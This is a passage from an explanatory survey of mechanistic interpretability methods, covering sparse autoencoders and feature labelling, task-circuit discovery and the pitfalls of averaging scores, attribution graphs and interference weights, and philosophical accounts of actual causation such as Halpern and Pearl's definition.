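The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sparsity penalty increases the loss for every active feature, so that only a few are active on any input.

The penalty also makes the feature activations too small. If a single feature is present with strength 1, training chooses the activation $c$ that minimises $(1 - c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is $c = 1 - \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by controlling sparsity directly, keeping only the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

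Researchers still have to choose $k$, and the choice can greatly affect the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report a test on artificial data with 128 known features. An autoencoder of this type recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. Researchers can't calculate this percentage for a language model because they don't have a list of its true features.

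The autoencoder's dictionary is fixed by design, so an active feature contributes the same direction on every input, and inputs can differ only in which features are active and how strongly. Researchers check how well the autoencoder reconstructs new activations. Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary can describe them, but not that the network uses these directions or that later layers respond to a given direction in the same way each time. The dictionary also isn't unique. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on identical data learn different features when they start from different random numbers.

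### Labelling the features

A trained autoencoder gives numbered directions, or features, without labels. There can be millions of them, so researchers have a language model write the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recorded when each feature was active over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they then gave 40 short excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it to describe the pattern. One feature was active on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

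The choice of excerpts affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using the excerpts with the highest activations often produces concise labels that fit those excerpts but miss much of what else activates the feature. Sampling evenly across activation strengths covers more cases but sometimes produces labels too vague to be useful.

Asking for one description assumes that the excerpts have one thing in common. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore consider a label weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples, better evidence if it also predicts which new excerpts activate the feature, and better still if it can distinguish those excerpts from near misses.

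Labelling systems test this to some extent. In the older method, a language model predicts the feature's activation on each token from the label alone, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. In detection, a cheaper method from Paulo and colleagues, a model uses the label to pick out the activating excerpts from a mixture.

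These scores are much less reliable for individual features than for whole dictionaries. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the features on new excerpts from the same body of text. For three of four scoring methods, including detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one set of excerpts overlapped with the ten highest on another at or near the level expected by chance, although average scores were mostly stable.

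Even a reliable detection score would cover only what activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues also describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. To test a label for such a feature, they change the feature's activation while the model writes and check whether the label fits the effect on the text.

### Finding a task circuit

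According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), most circuit studies start with a dataset of prompts that represent a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject. People define the task, and they may group together prompts that the network processes differently.

Each prompt then needs a corrupted version. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which changes the right verb from "are" to "is". For IOI, it replaces the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that the corrupted input largely defines the task. If a name is replaced with a random name, for example, the task becomes choosing the right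 name over a random one.

The next step is to score every connection on every prompt. Patching them one at a time would take over 32 million runs for 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the scores from gradients instead. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the score on prompt $x$ is

$$s(e; x) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the connections on a prompt.

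Hanna and colleagues improved on EAP with EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients calculation that Wu and Barez later used for single prompts. In their experiments, five steps were enough. The improvement was large for verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 connections, partly because EAP underestimated the importance of the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP block. For IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching quickly exceeded 0.8.

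The choice of scoring method can affect which components appear in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, another fast approximation. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared on average only 23% of the heads and MLP blocks found in either, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Researchers then average the scores over the dataset $D$:

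$$s_D(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s(e; x).$$

They rank the connections by this average and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on prompts held back for testing. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value, so that the circuit includes connections that lower performance as well as those that raise it. They also found that adding connections by a greedy search worked better than taking those with the highest scores.

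Rai and colleagues object that no step of this procedure tests whether the prompts share a mechanism. Averaging over the prompts produces a single circuit whether or not they do. The faithfulness test uses new prompts, but it only tests whether the chosen connections are enough to reproduce the behaviour.

### What the average can hide

Suppose that 60 of 100 prompts depend on connection $a$, the other 40 depend on connection $b$, and all 100 depend on connection $c$. Connections $a$ and $b$ each have an effect of 1.0 on the prompts that depend on them, and $c$ has an effect of 0.5. If the effects add together, their total in the full network is 1.5 on every prompt.

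| | 60 prompts | 40 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of $a$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of $b$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Effect of $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Faithfulness of {$a$, $c$} | 100% | 33% | 73% |
| Faithfulness of {$a$, $b$, $c$} | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Connections $a$ and $c$ have the two highest averages. The circuit containing them is completely faithful on 60 prompts but recovers only 0.5 out of 1.5 on the other 40. Its average of 73% is below the usual target, so a researcher would add $b$ and obtain a circuit that is completely faithful on every prompt. But no prompt uses all three connections, so it would be wrong to describe them as three parts of one mechanism for any of the 100 prompts. Rai and colleagues produced much the same situation in real models by mixing prompts from two tasks.

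If 75 prompts instead use $a$ and 25 use $b$, the circuit {$a$, $c$} has an average faithfulness of 83%. This meets the target, so the search stops. The published circuit would omit $b$, the most important connection for a quarter of the prompts.

Averaging across prompts can also cancel opposite effects. If a connection raises performance by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Ranking connections by absolute value doesn't help, because the absolute value is taken after averaging.

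Looking at the individual scores would reveal the problem in all of these cases. In the original example, the scores for $a$ are all 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.49, while those for $c$ never vary, and $b$ matters on exactly the prompts where $a$ doesn't. Researchers have to calculate these scores anyway, so looking at them before averaging takes little extra work. Real scores are noisy, so a wide spread alone doesn't prove that the average is hiding something, but independent noise would not produce two groups of prompts like this.

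Another method, which Li and Subramani used, is to compare circuits for single prompts with the task circuit, but a high average overlap can hide differences between prompts. In the example, the single-prompt circuits are {$a$, $c$} for 60 prompts and {$b$, $c$} for 40. Only $a$ and $c$ appear in at least half of these circuits. Together they cover all of each circuit in the first group and half of each circuit in the second, or 80% on average. If a component has to appear in every circuit, only $c$ remains and average coverage drops to 50%. For heads and MLP blocks in real models, Li and Subramani found that this stricter requirement reduced average coverage to 38.5%. Noise probably explains some of that drop, since one bad estimate among 1,000 prompts is enough to exclude a component.

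### Why look for shared structure

Features and circuits that many inputs share are still worth looking for, partly because averaging noisy scores across inputs improves accuracy. Combining several runs of the whole procedure also helps. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches on the same kind of prompt gave different circuits, and they recommend keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

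Shared explanations are also more concise. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) favour explanations that cover a wide range of effects with as few causes as possible, excluding trivial answers such as the whole network. The heads of the IOI circuit fall into a few recognisable roles, whereas the graph for a single IOI prompt has on average about three times as many nodes as the circuit has heads. A thousand such graphs would give more detail but would help few people understand GPT-2 small better. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues also note that researchers rarely measure how general an explanation is, because doing so requires carefully chosen examples that differ from the original ones.

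A better argument for shared explanations is that they make predictions about new inputs. If a single direction produces refusals, removing it should also affect requests nobody has tried yet, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. A heat map for one refusal implies nothing definite about the next prompt. The *MIB* benchmark tests such predictions on a small scale, using a private set of IOI sentences with names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

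Another reason to expect shared structure is that a network has a limited number of weights, and a separate mechanism for every dangerous word would use more of them than a single feature for harm. Each separate mechanism would also have fewer examples to learn from. Elhage and colleagues make the related point that when features are directions, a neuron in the next layer can pick them up in a single step, and that this may help a network generalise beyond the cases it has seen.

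This argument makes reuse likely but doesn't show how extensive it is. Even GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the name mover heads fail, so limited capacity does not rule out redundant components. Li and Subramani tracked how much the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reused components across prompts during training. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, which a steady pressure towards sharing would not easily explain.

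Some of the reuse is also too broad to explain a particular task. When Li and Subramani ablated a task's own EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they ablated circuits for other tasks. Many of the shared components may therefore be like connection $c$ in the example, which every prompt needs but which does not explain how the network arrives at "Mary".

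## Explaining one output with shared features

Features learned from many inputs can also help to explain a single output. The best-known method for this is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Most of the graph's nodes are features active on one prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

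### Transcoders and the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but not how an MLP block turns one set of features into another. A transcoder is a similar network that takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, with a sparse layer of features in between. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

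$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

The cross-layer design makes the graphs simpler. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph can't show even if the original network works that way.

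Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. That is too low to explain a particular output, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors (the numbers that rescale the residual stream before each block) at their values from the original run.

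The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. It is built to do so, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

### Edges, pruning and error nodes

Once attention and normalization are frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

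$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective weight, which adds up all the linear routes between them. Some routes go straight along the residual stream and others go through attention heads.

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on an Austin feature, so the edge between them is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Another feature contributes 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6, and the transcoder's errors contribute 0.3. The Austin feature's input is then 1.7, and the feature is active if its threshold is below 1.7.

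A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges, scale those entering each node to sum to 1, and measure each node's influence by adding up the strengths of all paths from it to the output. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of this influence, which typically removes nine nodes out of ten. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes" with similar roles. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

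The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as error nodes. These affect other nodes but have no inputs, so an explanation can't go back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a scrambled-spelling request to write malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both in the attribution graph. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. Dallas features also had direct positive connections to Austin features.

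The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from the graph of a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to use a representation of the state to find the capital. The test also shows that features identified on one prompt can have the expected effect on another, although these two prompts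 differ in only one word.

The effects on the output are better evidence than the effects on other features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both use the same linear weights. Longer chains are more uncertain. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model resemble those in the original model, but the discrepancies grow over further layers.

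The query circuits of Wu and Barez avoid this problem because they need no replacement model. But their nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the circuits would not directly identify Texas as an intermediate step.

### What the graph omits

Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends where it does. In the earlier example of multiplying 2 by 3, freezing the 3 would assign the whole output of 6 to the 2. Attribution graphs likewise assign a head's whole contribution to the information it copies and none to whatever directed its attention.

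The graph sometimes omits the most interesting part. Given a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to it. Similarly, when the model chooses 1945 from a list of options for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer "B" to the letter B in the list but doesn't explain why the model attended to that letter.

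*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. A head's attention score depends on the product of a vector at the position it attends from and another at the position it attends to. Splitting both vectors into features gives a contribution for each pair of features. On the Aunt Sally prompt, one important pair was features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at the earlier "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The new graphs use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLP blocks are no longer linear.

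The original graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answered a question may therefore depend on a suppressed feature that is missing from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

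### Why one graph does not cover other prompts

The features in a graph are available on every prompt, but much of the rest of the graph is specific to one run. The effective weights include that run's attention patterns, and the errors and the set of active features change from prompt to prompt.

The same behaviour can involve different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve, including those that seemed to represent "say during". Features from larger transcoders tended to be more specific. Grouping features by hand makes a single graph easier to read, but makes it harder to tell whether two graphs contain the same mechanism.

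In their part of a review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

A more general explanation might come from the part of the effective weight that never changes. The virtual weight from one feature to another is the direct effect that the network's weights imply, whatever the prompt. For the route along the residual stream, it is

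$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

which measures how closely what the source writes matches what the target reads. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives that route's contribution to the edge.

A map of all the virtual weights would apply to every prompt, but many of the weights are misleading. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to apparently unrelated concepts. Across a sample of features, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights joined pairs of features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

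These are probably interference weights, which are virtual weights that arise because features share limited space and are useless or harmful to the network's predictions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights. An edge appears in a graph only if both features it connects are active, so large weights between features that never occur together are left out.

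### Interference in a toy model

Olah and colleagues return to the small network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

They treat it as a very simple circuit that should copy each feature to itself. Ideally, the virtual weights $W^\top W$ would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. That is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

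In the earlier pentagon of five features, for example, the virtual weight between unit vectors is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for other pairs. A bias of −0.31 removes the false signals if only one feature is active. But if the two features on either side of a third are both active, the third receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The active features each receive 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU sets to zero, so the output contains only the third feature, which was absent from the input.

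Olah and colleagues trained larger versions, including one that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a network with a more complicated target, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small weights would not separate them.

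Researchers can define interference in at least two ways. They can subtract the ideal weight from the observed one, or remove a weight and see whether the network's predictions get worse. The first method requires the ideal weights, which researchers know in a toy model because they chose the target, but don't know in a language model. The second can be used on a language model, but applying it to every pair of features in a large one would take too much computation.

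Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper approximation that multiplies each virtual weight by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]},$$

the source's average activation when the target is active, giving more weight to stronger target activations. For the feature that promotes the names of games, this brought many more understandable connections to the top. But it can also give a high rank to extremely small weights, and it misses a feature that works by preventing another from becoming active, since the two rarely occur together.

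### Interference in a small language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) tested these ideas on a transformer small enough for much more direct measurements. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so all its virtual weights are fixed products of matrices. With a transcoder of 4,096 features in place of the MLP block, there are about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

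| Virtual weights | Millions |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to outputs | 21.0 |
| Features to outputs | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions to outputs, through attention heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention heads | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that determine attention | 104.9 |

These weights can't all vary independently. The 21 million in the first row, for instance, depend on only about 2.1 million trained parameters, so changing one weight to improve a prediction also changes others.

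The model correctly predicts that "E" comes after "IN" at the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the outputs makes "utions" more likely, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues use two measures to find out how much such weights matter.

Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output token $j$ with probability $p_j$, it is

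$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

Suppose the source is active with strength 1. A weight of 2 on a token with a probability of 0.001 has an effectiveness of about 0.002. A weight of 1 on a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, over 50 times as much. The larger weight has less effect because its token remains very unlikely.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. For the same kind of weight, helpfulness is

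$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j \text{ is correct}}\Big].$$

If $j$ is never correct, the second term is always zero, and a positive weight makes the first term negative, so removing the weight always reduces the loss. In the example with a probability of 0.001, removing it reduces the loss by less than 0.001 nats, so training does little to correct the weight. The "utions" weight is harmful in this way, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

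Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The ranking worked less well for one feature, which responds mainly to word endings in French and other European languages, though its largest virtual weights favour Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved those weights down but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones near the top. The raw weights were not always misleading, since a feature for Chinese text had large, helpful weights on the tokens needed to write Chinese characters.

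Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% increased the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by less than 0.1. An increase of 0.1 nats means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average. Removing 99%, which left roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, seriously damaged performance.

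Interference was common but weak. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, and their combined benefit was about 13 times the combined harm from the harmful ones. Even counting only statistically clear cases, the full model has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights, far more than its 2.9 million parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total benefit would require keeping 2.43% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, assuming that the effects of removing weights add up.

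Avoiding interference was a good reason to study one prompt at a time, but these results suggest that a general description would still be long without interference, because most of its length would come from useful connections. The evidence is from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, so the proportions may differ in other models.

### Combining many graphs

Another approach is to compute graphs for many prompts and summarise them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this with attribution profiles, which record which input tokens contributed to a feature's activation on a prompt and which possible outputs the feature made more or less likely. The method groups features whose profiles are similar across prompts, and a language model then describes each group. To score a description, another model predicts the profile from it.

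Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on questions about state capitals with Llama 3.1 8B, using individual neurons as the features. For eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin", predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input profiles, about the same as for human-written labels. For outputs, the correlations were 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the human labels. ADAG keeps the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions, which probably raises its scores.

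The groups are less clear-cut. A standard measure of group separation, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.19 for 64 groups and 0.07 for 16. The researchers also choose the number of groups, so the method does not determine how many distinct roles there are.

ADAG compares two features only on prompts where both appear in the graph, and sets their similarity to zero if there are no such prompts. This could separate features that have the same function on different prompts, like the various features for "during", unless other features link them. Averaging over shared prompts can also hide the ones where two features behave differently.

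Summaries can lose detail as well. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs (2026)* describes a simpler automatic method that gives useful labels to many graphs, but its labels for arithmetic are too coarse to capture the known structure.

### Can a general description be short?

Turner and colleagues' count of tens of millions of numbers depends on describing their model as connections between individual tokens and features. The model's original 2.9 million parameters describe it exactly with fewer numbers, though not in a form that people can understand. Turner and colleagues suspect that other units, such as languages or parts of speech, might need fewer connections.

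Another possibility is to divide up the parameters instead of the activations, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does. Such methods look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between these components, so dividing up the parameters may not remove the problem.

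Restricting the description to one task helps. Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights between features active on two-digit addition problems, and most of the connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 and features for adding numbers that end in 7 and 8 both fed into features for answers that end in 5. These connections describe a method that applies to many problems, while the graph for 36 + 59 shows only one use of it. The map for the 18-layer model is still large, with 2,931 features for a task that children learn as a short procedure.

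Part of the reason is that a feature can't detect a sum in one step from separate inputs for the two numbers. If its total input is high enough to activate it for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be high enough for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these two pairs together contain the same four inputs. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations of numbers.

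Transcoders may also make the description longer than necessary. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen discuss evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, and report that transcoders break this structure into many separate features. The geometric account is much shorter and covers many additions at once, but it seems incomplete because Ameisen and colleagues found important features it does not describe, such as those for numbers that begin with 95.

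A short general description is therefore most plausible for tasks that follow a rule. For tasks that depend on facts, a short description could explain how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, but no rule implies that the capital of Texas is Austin. A description that predicted the answer for every state would also have to list the capitals.

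## What explains a single event

One can often find out why a network gave a particular output without a general description of the network, which may have to be very long. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. Even a full record of AlphaGo's parameters and states doesn't directly show which part of the board's pattern was the actual cause of a certain move.

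### Causal histories, processes and interventions

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. One event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would not have happened or would have been much less likely. An event's causal history contains everything that leads to it through chains of such dependence. A car crash depends on the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also on the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. People who name different things as "the cause" of the crash need not disagree, since each may be naming a different part of the same history.

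None of these claims is about what usually happens on icy roads. Lewis also thought that explanation has no natural unit, and that an explanation can give more or less information, including negative information. By this standard, if a model refuses a question about coke and answers the same question about lemonade, the comparison explains part of the refusal. An attribution graph may explain more of it. Even finding that a suspected feature played no part would help explain it.

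Wesley Salmon located causation in the physical processes that connect events. In the later version of this account, a cause passes a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, to its effect. This is hard to apply to a transformer, and Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, asks what the conserved quantity would be. The best candidate may be what an attention head writes to the residual stream, which stays there as later components add to the stream, unless one of them cancels it.

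Process accounts also struggle with prevention. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for being unable to answer that are active by default. When a familiar name suppresses them, they pass nothing on to the answer, yet the model might have declined to answer if they had stayed active.

James Woodward's account, which is based on interventions, requires an explanation to answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" (quoted in Beckers 2022, *Causal Explanations and XAI*). The explanation has to show how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different in various ways. Ablation and activation patching are interventions of this kind. The requirement brings in some generality, because the explanation must cover a range of values and not only the actual one. But the range can consist of changes to a single prompt, so the explanation need not hold for any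 other prompt.

### Why this rather than that?

Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, and he explained why he went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington by citing an invitation from Monash University. His liking for good friends and good philosophy was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places. For Lewis, then, we answer a "rather than" question by giving the parts of the actual history that would have been absent from the history of the alternative.

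That condition seems too weak. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still have been absent from the history of a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. The philosopher Peter Lipton's condition handles this better because it requires a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative. If both universities invited Lewis, the explanation has to be some other difference.

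The logit difference for indirect object identification (IOI) makes the question contrastive in the same way. A head that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally does not change the difference between them. It may help explain why GPT-2 small produced a name rather than some other word, but not why it produced "Mary" rather than "John". The choice of baseline adds a second contrast, between inputs.

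Some contrastive questions have no answer. Lewis held that we can explain a chance event, but not why it happened rather than another possible outcome, because the causal history would have been the same either way. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If "Mary" has a probability of 60% and the program draws "John", an interpretability method can explain the probabilities, but nothing in the network explains why the program drew "John" rather than "Mary".

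### Defining an actual cause

The simplest test for a cause, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would not have happened without it. Ablating a component and rerunning the network is a but-for test. The test gives the wrong answer when something else would have produced the same outcome, and much of the work on actual causation is an attempt to fix this problem.

Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation by variables and by equations that determine each variable from others. A trained network already has this form, since each component computes its value from earlier ones. They and others have revised their definition several times. In the version from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, take a model $M$ in a context $u$, which for a network is the input. A set of variables $X$ with values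 $x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables $X$ really have the values $x$, and $\varphi$ really occurs.
2. There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w$, such that setting $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at $w$ prevents the outcome:
$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi.$$
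3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition is the but-for test when $W$ is empty. Otherwise it lets one hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. The two earlier versions also allow values they did not have, subject to further restrictions.

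The difference matters for a unit that outputs 1 if either of its inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. Andreas and Günther (2022) use a similar case, in which either of two neurons is enough to excite a third, to show why such cases are a problem for counterfactual accounts. Suppose both inputs are 1. Setting $A$ to 0 leaves the output at 1, whether or not one holds $B$ at its actual value of 1, so $A$ by itself fails the second condition, and so does $B$. Setting both to 0 changes the output, so the pair is the actual cause and each input is only part of it. Under the earlier versions, one may set $B$ to 0 first. The output then depends on $A$, so $A$ is a cause by itself, and so is $B$ by the same argument.

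If the unit needs both inputs, each passes the but-for test, and every version of the definition counts each one as a cause. The modified definition therefore separates the two cases, and so does the degree of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) presents this degree as an extension of the all-or-nothing notion of a cause. In its simplest form it is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on the variable in question.

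| With both inputs on | Unit needs both (AND) | Either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score of each input | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each input, zero baseline | ½ | ½ |
| Earlier definitions | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified definition | Each is a cause | The pair is the cause |
| Degree of responsibility of each input | 1 | ½ |

The two units have the same Shapley values on this input. Their removal scores differ, but a reader might take the zeros to mean that neither input mattered.

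The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. Suppose a second network computes the same OR function through three hidden units, one for "only $A$", one for "only $B$" and one for "both". When both inputs are on, only the third unit is active. Setting $A$ to 0 while holding the "only $B$" unit at its actual value of 0 drops the output to 0, so $A$ is now a cause by itself. Halpern discusses a forest fire with this structure, started by lightning and a dropped match, and considers the result reasonable because without the lightning, the fire would have happened by a different mechanism.

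Two networks that agree on every input can therefore have different actual causes for the same output, provided that the causal model includes their hidden units. Attribution scores that satisfy implementation invariance cannot differ in this way. Sensitivity to hidden units is useful to someone who wants to know how a network reached its output, but it also makes the answer depend on whether one treats neurons, heads or learned features as the variables. Halpern and Pearl accept such dependence and argue that it rightly focuses debate on which model is the better representation.

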